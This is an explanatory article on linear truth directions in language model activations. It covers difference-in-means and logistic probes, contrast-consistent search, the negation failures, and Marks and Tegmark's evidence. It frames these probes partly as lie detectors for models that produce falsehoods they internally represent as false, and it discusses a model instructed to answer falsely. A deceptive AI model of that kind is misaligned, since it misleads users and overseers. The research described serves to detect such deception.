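# Linear truth directions in language models and how they fared in generalization tests

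## What a truth direction is and how it is tested

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers and compute with them to predict the next word. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these lists along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. Since 2022, several research groups have reported finding such directions. Others have tested them on negated sentences, arithmetic, altered prompts and deliberate lies, with mixed results.

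A reliable truth direction would let people check a model's statements without having to trust the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of getting people to report their beliefs honestly, such as paying for accurate forecasts, do not work on a system that cannot receive payment. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number inside the system.

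### From text to activations

Take the prompt "New Orleans is in", Herrmann and Levinstein's example. The model splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a starting vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to what is already there:

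vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Its value at one token and one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, giving "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

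Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. Most truth probes therefore read the residual stream at the closing full stop.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so researchers look for concepts in directions that combine many coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept can correspond to a fixed direction, and that an activation's projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses, and it has known counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak form says only that some concepts are linear, so experiments are needed to determine whether truth is one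 of them.

Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim has no definite meaning until it specifies a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. In one of their examples, a small model was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. A probe can fail because the researcher has picked a concept slightly different from the one the model represents.

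### A linear probe worked by hand

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its projection onto one learned direction. Suppose each of a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and four statements about two cities produced the invented values in the first four rows below.

| Statement | Activation | Activation minus training mean | Score along (3, −1) | Score along (1, −1) |
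|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 1) | (0.5, −1.5) | 3 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 2) | (−2.5, −0.5) | −7 | −2 |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (6, 3) | (2.5, 0.5) | 7 | 2 |
| Tokyo is in France (false) | (3, 4) | (−0.5, 1.5) | −3 | −2 |
| New: Rome is in Italy (true) | (5, 3) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| New: Lima is in Peru (true) | (5, 5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 2 | −1 |

The true activations average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, −1), the direction from false to true. To score the Rome statement, the probe subtracts the mean of the four training activations, (3.5, 2.5), from the statement's activation, which leaves (1.5, 0.5). It then multiplies this by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products to get 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. The score is positive, so the probe labels the statement true.

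This is a difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call mass-mean. With h for a centred activation, its formulas are

θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

p(true) = σ(θ · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. It has nothing to optimise. The commoner method, logistic regression, keeps the form p(true) = σ(w · h) but searches for the w that makes the training labels most probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(true) over the true statements and −log(1 − p(true)) over the false ones.

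Difference-in-means and logistic regression can give different directions, as the example in the table shows. Changing a statement from false to true moves its activation by (3, −1) for both cities, and changing the city from Paris to Tokyo moves it by (2, 2). When a line can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between them, here (1, −1), along which the city makes no difference to the score. This direction is good for classifying statements, but it is a worse guess at how the model stores truth because it is tilted away from the shift that truth produces. Marks and Tegmark prefer difference-in-means for this reason. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they deliberately tilt the probe to classify better, multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. They prove that, under idealised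 assumptions about the data, this gives the same direction as logistic regression.

Both directions sort the four training statements perfectly, yet they give opposite answers on Lima.

### Three claims and three kinds of test

Papers on truth directions make up to three claims, which readers often conflate. The weakest is that some probe can decode truth from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that a single direction works for all kinds of statements. The third is that the model uses this direction when it produces its output.

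Held-out accuracy measures how well a probe can decode truth from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark train each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and test it on the remaining 20%. The split is necessary because activations have so many dimensions. One of their datasets holds 354 negated statements about Spanish words, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always separate 354 points, even if they are labelled at random. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore warns of spurious correlations. Researchers also train probes on shuffled labels, or on a model with random weights, to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to do better than complex ones in the shuffled-label comparison, but that the comparison suits properties of single words and is harder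 to apply to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

Transfer tests check whether one direction works across domains. Researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another that differs in topic, form or task. As an example of how this could fail, the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as metaphor. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement for a single direction uniformity, and add that a direction whose sign flips from one subject to the next does not meet it. A failed transfer does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth in the new domain, because a new probe trained there may succeed. In that case, truth is decodable in both domains, but along different directions.

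Transfer results are usually reported as an AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 4 and 1 and two false ones score −4 and 2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, which is a much more informative failure than 0.5. AUROC also ignores the cut-off between "true" and "false". If the cut-off were 0 and a new topic raised all four scores by 10, the probe would label every statement true and its accuracy would drop to 50%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.75. A high AUROC on a new dataset therefore shows that the ordering carried over, but someone using the probe would still need to find the right cut-off.

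Researchers also compare two probes by the angle between their directions. Cosine similarity is w · v divided by the product of the lengths of w and v. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. The two probes in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.89, yet they give different results for Lima. Lee and colleagues point out that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine typically has an absolute value of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 between two truth probes is far above chance even though their directions are 78 degrees apart.

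Testing whether a model uses a truth direction requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change an activation along the direction while the model is running and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark show the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third without a label, and record the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then add θ to the activations of a false statement, scaled so that the probe would score the average shifted false statement the same as the average true one. They scale the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does true statements. If true statements averaged 0.8, false ones −0.6, and shifted false ones 0.1, the effect would be 0.7 / 1.4, or one half. Researchers can also delete the direction from the activation and check whether the output gets worse. Barez and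 colleagues caution that an unchanged output after deletion proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

The information a probe can decode from a model's activations is not always what the model uses to produce its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely, and broke the activations at one layer into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction does influence answers, but most of the features it weighs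 heavily are not the ones that affect the output most. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some activations revealed the count but no longer affected the prediction, while others changed the prediction although probes could read little from them.

### Input truth, output correctness and lying

"Truth" has several meanings in this literature. Marks and Tegmark study input truth, in which the model processes a finished statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", without being asked anything, and the probe classifies the statement as true or false. Output correctness refers to whether an answer the model produces is correct. Poulis and colleagues, who also study input truth, treat work on output correctness as a parallel line of research. A probe for output correctness may pick up signs of doubt or difficulty that don't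 arise when the model processes someone else's sentence.

A model lies when it produces a false statement although its activations carry the information that the statement is false. A model that names the wrong capital because it learned the wrong fact in training is incorrect but is not lying. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and then places Paris in Egypt has written something false but has also followed instructions. Marks and Tegmark exclude both deception and this kind of compliance from their definition of truth. If a probe was trained on the truth of input statements, applying it to lies is therefore another transfer test, and high accuracy on city statements does not guarantee that the probe will pass.

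### Why high accuracy cannot rule out a confound

A confound is a property that correlates with truth in the training data, so a probe may learn it instead of truth. Suppose every true statement in a dataset has some property C and every false one lacks it. A perfect probe for C and a perfect probe for truth would then give the same label to every statement, including the held-out 20% and any more statements collected from the same source. Researchers can distinguish the two probes only by testing them on true statements that lack C or false statements that have it.

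In simple statements about cities, truth tends to coincide with close association between words. "Paris" is much more closely associated with "France" than with "Japan" in ordinary text. The word "not" breaks this link, because "Paris is not in France" is false but still contains two closely associated words. Early truth probes failed on sentences of this kind. Plausibility, meaning the probability a model assigns to a text, is similar to association, and well-chosen test sentences can also separate it from truth.

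Other confounds are much harder to remove. Researchers need undisputed statements to label a dataset, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that such statements also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot use their own data to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Causal interventions have the same limitation. If a model answered "TRUE" based on what most people believe, shifting its activations along the direction for common belief would also flip its answers. Researchers could separate truth from these confounds using questions where common belief is wrong or experts are divided, but where experts are divided, there are no agreed labels for testing the probe.

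## The first truth probes and their failure on negated sentences, 2022–2023

Most truth probes are trained on statements that people have already labelled true or false, but a probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. The method uses the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few other features of a model to follow this pattern, so a direction that did would probably represent truth.

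### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) begins with yes-no questions. Researchers attach each answer to the question to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. A normalization step is meant to remove the first difference by subtracting the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". Suppose an activation had two numbers, the first depending only on the ending and the second only on truth. The cat pair might be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the pair for "Are cats fish?" might be (5, −1) and (−5, 1). The "Yes" mean is (5, 0) and the "No" mean is (−5, 0). Subtracting them turns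 the first pair into (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the second into (0, −1) and (0, 1), so only the truth coordinate still varies.

A linear probe converts each normalized activation into a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero only when one of them is 0. The table shows the loss for the cat pair under five possible probes.

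| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, and without the consistency term it could do so by outputting 0. To classify a question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the first row this gives 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

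The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS therefore sorts texts into two groups but does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so CCS accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also describe how to identify the true group without labels. If two statements land in different groups, the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, so the group it lands in is the false one.

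"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the five models that had not been trained on most of these datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. CCS reached 82.1% on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, but only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model with the decoder-only design of OpenAI's GPT series.

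Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS could recover right answers from a model that was giving wrong ones. They put a string of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models answered about as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result matters most for lie detection, but it holds only for UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. A prefix of correct answers also had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual, rather than because the model imitated the false answers.

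In transfer tests, a CCS probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. However, they normalized each dataset separately and decided which group to call "true" separately for each test set. If the direction had pointed the opposite way on a new task, the score would have been just as high. The experiment is therefore evidence for a shared line, but it could not show that true statements always lie towards the same end of it.

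### A classifier trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labeled statements, the more usual approach. Their dataset has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote true statements from the rows of a table of properties, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, had two people check them, and removed 48 that at least one checker questioned.

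SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes the activation at the last word of a statement as input. It has three ReLU layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by a sigmoid that outputs the probability that the statement is true. The ReLU layers make the classifier nonlinear, so it can separate true statements from false ones even when no linear boundary can. Its success is therefore evidence that truth can be decoded from activations, but not that a single truth direction exists.

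To test transfer between topics, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For Facebook's OPT-6.7b, the best of the five layers they tried averaged 71.0% accuracy, with 60.6% on animals and 81.3% on cities. For Llama-2-7B, the best layer averaged 83.0%, with 69.4% on elements and 92.2% on cities. Asking OPT itself whether statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. The classifier fitted 86.4% of the real training labels but only 62.5% of shuffled ones, so it was not simply memorising its training data.

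The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its accuracy was 64% at the best layer, because it labelled too many sentences true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a higher cut-off, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They suspected that the classifier was accepting any sentence that seemed plausible.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on affirmative statements. Two of the example sentences whose scores they list contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false and received low scores. A classifier that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would also have given them low scores, so these examples don't show whether Azaria and Mitchell's classifier handled negation correctly.

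### The negation tests

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. For each dataset and layer they kept the best of ten probes, which slightly inflates the results. On affirmative statements about a topic the probe had not trained on, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. It was highest on the capitals dataset, which overlaps heavily with the cities dataset.

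They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

One set of probes was trained on affirmative statements from six datasets, leaving out the dataset on the topic under test. A second set was trained on all seven datasets plus negated statements from the other topic. The probes tested on negated facts, for example, were also trained on 550 negated statements about companies.

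| Topic and layer | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, affirmative training only | Negated statements, training with the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
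| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

When the probes were trained only on affirmative statements, five of the six results were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right. If the layer 56 probe for facts had ignored "not", it would have scored about 18% on negated statements. It scored 37.3%, still worse than guessing, so "not" did affect its scores, though not in the right way. Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy rather than AUROC, so their results don't show how much of the failure came from ranking false statements above true ones and how much came from scores shifting past the cut-off.

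Adding negations from another topic to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%, still far below the affirmative results. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general sentences. They acknowledged that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. *Truth is Universal* (2024) later attributed the failure to training only on affirmative sentences.

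CCS failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann used pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". These pairs are closer to the simple examples Burns and colleagues use to explain CCS than to the long prompts they tested it on. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest score CCS can get. At layer 56, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. The probe was detecting the word "not", which satisfies the loss because every pair contains exactly one negated sentence, so the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one of them is near 0.

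Normalization was supposed to prevent this, but subtracting the means only aligns the averages of the two groups, and a nonlinear probe can still tell them apart by other differences in how their activations are spread. Levinstein and Herrmann's published figures come from a small nonlinear network, although they found similar results with other set-ups. At layer 52 the probe found some other low-loss solution instead of separating the groups by negation, and its accuracy was 50.2%. They thought a better normalization might well fix the problem with negation, but they had a more general objection to both methods.

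### What the labels leave open

A supervised probe learns to predict labels, which it can do equally well by detecting truth or a confound that fits the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this with a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the ground and then classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

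For affirmative statements, the confound could be "true and contains no negation", "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can rule out some of these by adding suitable sentences, as the negation tests did, but to rule out all of them they would need sentences that they cannot label reliably, such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices".

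Labelling errors make this worse. The scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. If the dataset labels a textbook simplification as true, a probe for "found in textbooks" matches the label when a probe for truth does not, so training favours the textbook probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann also distinguish a probe's predictions from the model's beliefs. In their example, an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast well by reversing what the uncle says. These forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle does not act on them. Likewise, information that a probe decodes is not a belief of the model unless the model uses it.

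CCS avoids the labelling problem because it can also train on disputed statements. But many properties obey the same logic as truth, so a consistency requirement of this kind cannot single out truth. For example, the negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of the two add up to 1 for any statement x. The same holds if any other property replaces common belief.

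### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned the objection to CCS into a proof. Take any yes-no property of a question, for example whether it mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let a probe output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

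confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that mention an animal.

A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. If both of a probe's probabilities are replaced by 1 minus their value wherever it disagrees with another classifier, the probe gives that classifier's answers and its loss stays the same. For the cat pair, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss that treats values near 0 and values near 1 alike. The original confidence loss would change, because it is lower when one value is near 0 but not when one is near 1.

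The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test this. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", using the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. Then they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points.

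On ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. With the extra words, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the 50 probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods did the same: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains such failures by noting that normalization removes the most prominent difference within contrast pairs, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

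Both texts in a pair end in the same word, yet the probe has to give them opposite scores, so the word alone cannot explain this result. The activations must also contain a component that depends on the combination of the word and the answer, with "positive" plus "Shed" on the same side as "negative" plus "Banana". Researchers would be unlikely to look for this component, but it was prominent enough for the probes to find it.

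Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have detected only whether the answer matched the word used for her opinion, so the result does not prove that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

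In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, but it included no one's opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer here, so the effect is weaker than in the other two experiments.

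The consistency loss may not be what made CCS work. PCA makes no use of logical consistency, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. On this view, CCS worked mostly because of the contrast pairs, which cancel out much of what two nearly identical texts have in common.

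### The dispute at the end of 2023

By December 2023, the evidence against CCS was stronger than the evidence against truth directions in general. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, even on one dataset where every unsupervised method performed at chance on T5. However, they report its accuracy only on the training data.

Collin Burns conjectured in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues conjectured that there would be many more. They reasoned that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge.

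Another problem was that researchers can label what they know, but they have no agreed way to establish what a model knows, and they would have no labels for a model that knew more than any person. Levinstein and Herrmann thought no lie detector existed yet, but they did not conclude that models lack beliefs. They argued that tracking truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. Marks and Tegmark replied to the negation result in October 2023, using linear probes and datasets that included negated statements.

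## Evidence for a linear representation of truth, 2023

The results of the negation tests could mean that language models have no single representation of truth, or that they have one but the probes missed it because they could succeed on their training data by learning something else. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark argued for the second explanation, at least in larger models. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using plots of the activations, transfer tests and causal interventions.

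### Datasets with one template each

Marks and Tegmark wanted to study how a model represents truth, separately from how much it knows. A probe may fail on a difficult statement because the model does not know the answer or because the label is wrong, and neither is evidence against a truth direction. They therefore wrote short, undisputed statements that their models were very likely to understand. Each dataset covers one topic and uses one sentence template.

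| Dataset | Example or template | Label | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | True | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | False | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | False | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False | 1,980 |
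| Smaller than | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. | True | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | True if both halves are | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | True if at least one half is | 1,500 |

The way Marks and Tegmark built their datasets blocks some obvious shortcuts. For false statements about which country a city is in, they picked each country as often as it occurs in the true statements. Many large cities are in China, so if they had picked the false countries evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with several meanings. In the conjunctions, each of the two statements is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so the conjunction is true half the time.

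For harder tests, they adapted three datasets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies. One of them labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which illustrates why they did not want to train on such data.

### Locating the relevant activations

A 13-billion-parameter model produces an activation at every token in each of its 40 layers. To find which activations matter for judging a statement, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from one run of the model into another, a technique called activation patching.

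Their prompt opened with two labelled examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan (TRUE) and one placing Hanoi in Poland (FALSE). It ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They first ran a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one from the Toronto prompt. They recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for each run. The more this value rose, the more that activation mattered to the model's answer.

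In the 13B model, three groups of activations had a clear effect. The first was at the name of the city, where the two prompts differ. The second held the model's finished prediction. When Marks and Tegmark converted these activations directly into words, the most probable were "true", "True" and "TRUE". The third was at "Canada" and the full stop after it. Both prompts contain these tokens, so any difference between the activations there must have come from the city name earlier in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model gathers information about the whole statement, including whether it is true, at the end of the statement. The 70B model did this less consistently, depending on the context.

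Patching replaces the whole vector, so it shows where the information is but not what it is. The activation at the full stop of the Toronto statement may encode whether the statement is true, but it may also encode other facts about Toronto. Marks and Tegmark used the patching result to choose where to measure. They took most of their later measurements at the full stop, and in the 13B model they read layer 15.

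### What the plots show

Marks and Tegmark gave the models bare statements, with no TRUE/FALSE examples, and plotted the activations along their top two principal components. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups. Truth was therefore one of the largest sources of variation in these activations, even without any instruction to judge the statements.

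The fixed templates help produce this result by removing most other variation. The statements about companies use three templates, and their top components mostly separate the templates. However, true and false statements in the harder datasets did separate to some degree when Marks and Tegmark plotted them along the components found for cities. They also published interactive plots for the original LLaMA-13B that show other features. For number comparisons, one axis follows the absolute difference between the two numbers. Conjunctions about cities separate into true and false four layers later than plain statements about cities, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts before the whole.

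The directions separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. At layer 12 of the 13B model, true and false statements separated cleanly in both the cities and negated cities datasets, but along nearly perpendicular axes. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions became perpendicular with depth, then aligned in later layers. Poulis and colleagues later found a matching pattern with probes. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative facts had an AUROC near 0 on their negations, but by the middle layers it transferred well.

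Representations of number comparisons changed with model size. In the 7B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two datasets. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both datasets.

Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's mean before plotting, because a set of statements and its negated version would otherwise lie in different places. The plots can therefore show that two datasets share a direction, but not that the same cut-off would separate true from false statements in both.

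### A feature that changes sign

To explain the misalignments, Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations contain one feature that correlates with truth in both datasets and another that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For cities and negated cities, the second feature might be how closely the words in a statement are associated, which adding "not" doesn't change.

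The table gives each feature an invented value of 1 or −1.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

Going from false to true changes the truth and association features by (2, 2) for affirmative statements and by (2, −2) for negated ones, which are perpendicular directions. If the model represents association three times as strongly, the directions become (2, 6) and (2, −6), which are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.8. If it represents truth three times as strongly, they become (6, 2) and (6, −2), with a cosine of 0.8. A gradual change in the relative strength of the two features is enough to produce every arrangement in the plots. *Truth is Universal* later built this idea into a model with a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive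 direction, t_P.

The account also predicts that training a probe on statements together with their opposites will improve transfer. Among the four statements, the features of the true ones average (1, 0) and those of the false ones average (−1, 0), so association cancels out and the two averages differ only in truth.

The plots do not show what the sign-changing feature is, and Marks and Tegmark call the two-feature account their best guess. In number comparisons, the feature would have to be something other than word association, perhaps whether the first number is larger.

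Marks and Tegmark also proposed that models represent more general concepts as they get bigger, moving from surface features through "close association" or "accurate factual recall" to truth. A later paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), gives some support for this in small models. It measured how far apart true and false statements lie compared with the spread within each class. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio peaked clearly only for Spanish translations, and the other topics showed little separation at any layer.

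*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used a one-layer transformer to demonstrate one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would develop a truth feature. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so recognising that one statement was false helped to predict the next. The transformer memorised individual facts within a few steps, but began to separate true from false linearly only much later.

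### Why logistic regression can miss the direction

The example with Paris and Tokyo illustrated the weakness that Marks and Tegmark see in logistic regression. When an unrelated feature, in that example the city, is not perpendicular to truth, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction. Difference-in-means avoids this tilt if the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements, because the feature then has the same average in both and subtracting one average from the other removes it. If the feature correlates with truth, the subtraction does not remove it, so difference-in-means does not protect against confounds.

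In that example, difference-in-means gave (3, −1) and logistic regression approached (1, −1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) calls a direction like the first a pattern, which describes how activations differ when a concept changes, and a direction like the second a filter, which is good for reading the concept from activations. Multiplying the filter by the activations' covariance matrix yields the pattern. For the four training statements, that matrix has the rows (3.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (3, −1).

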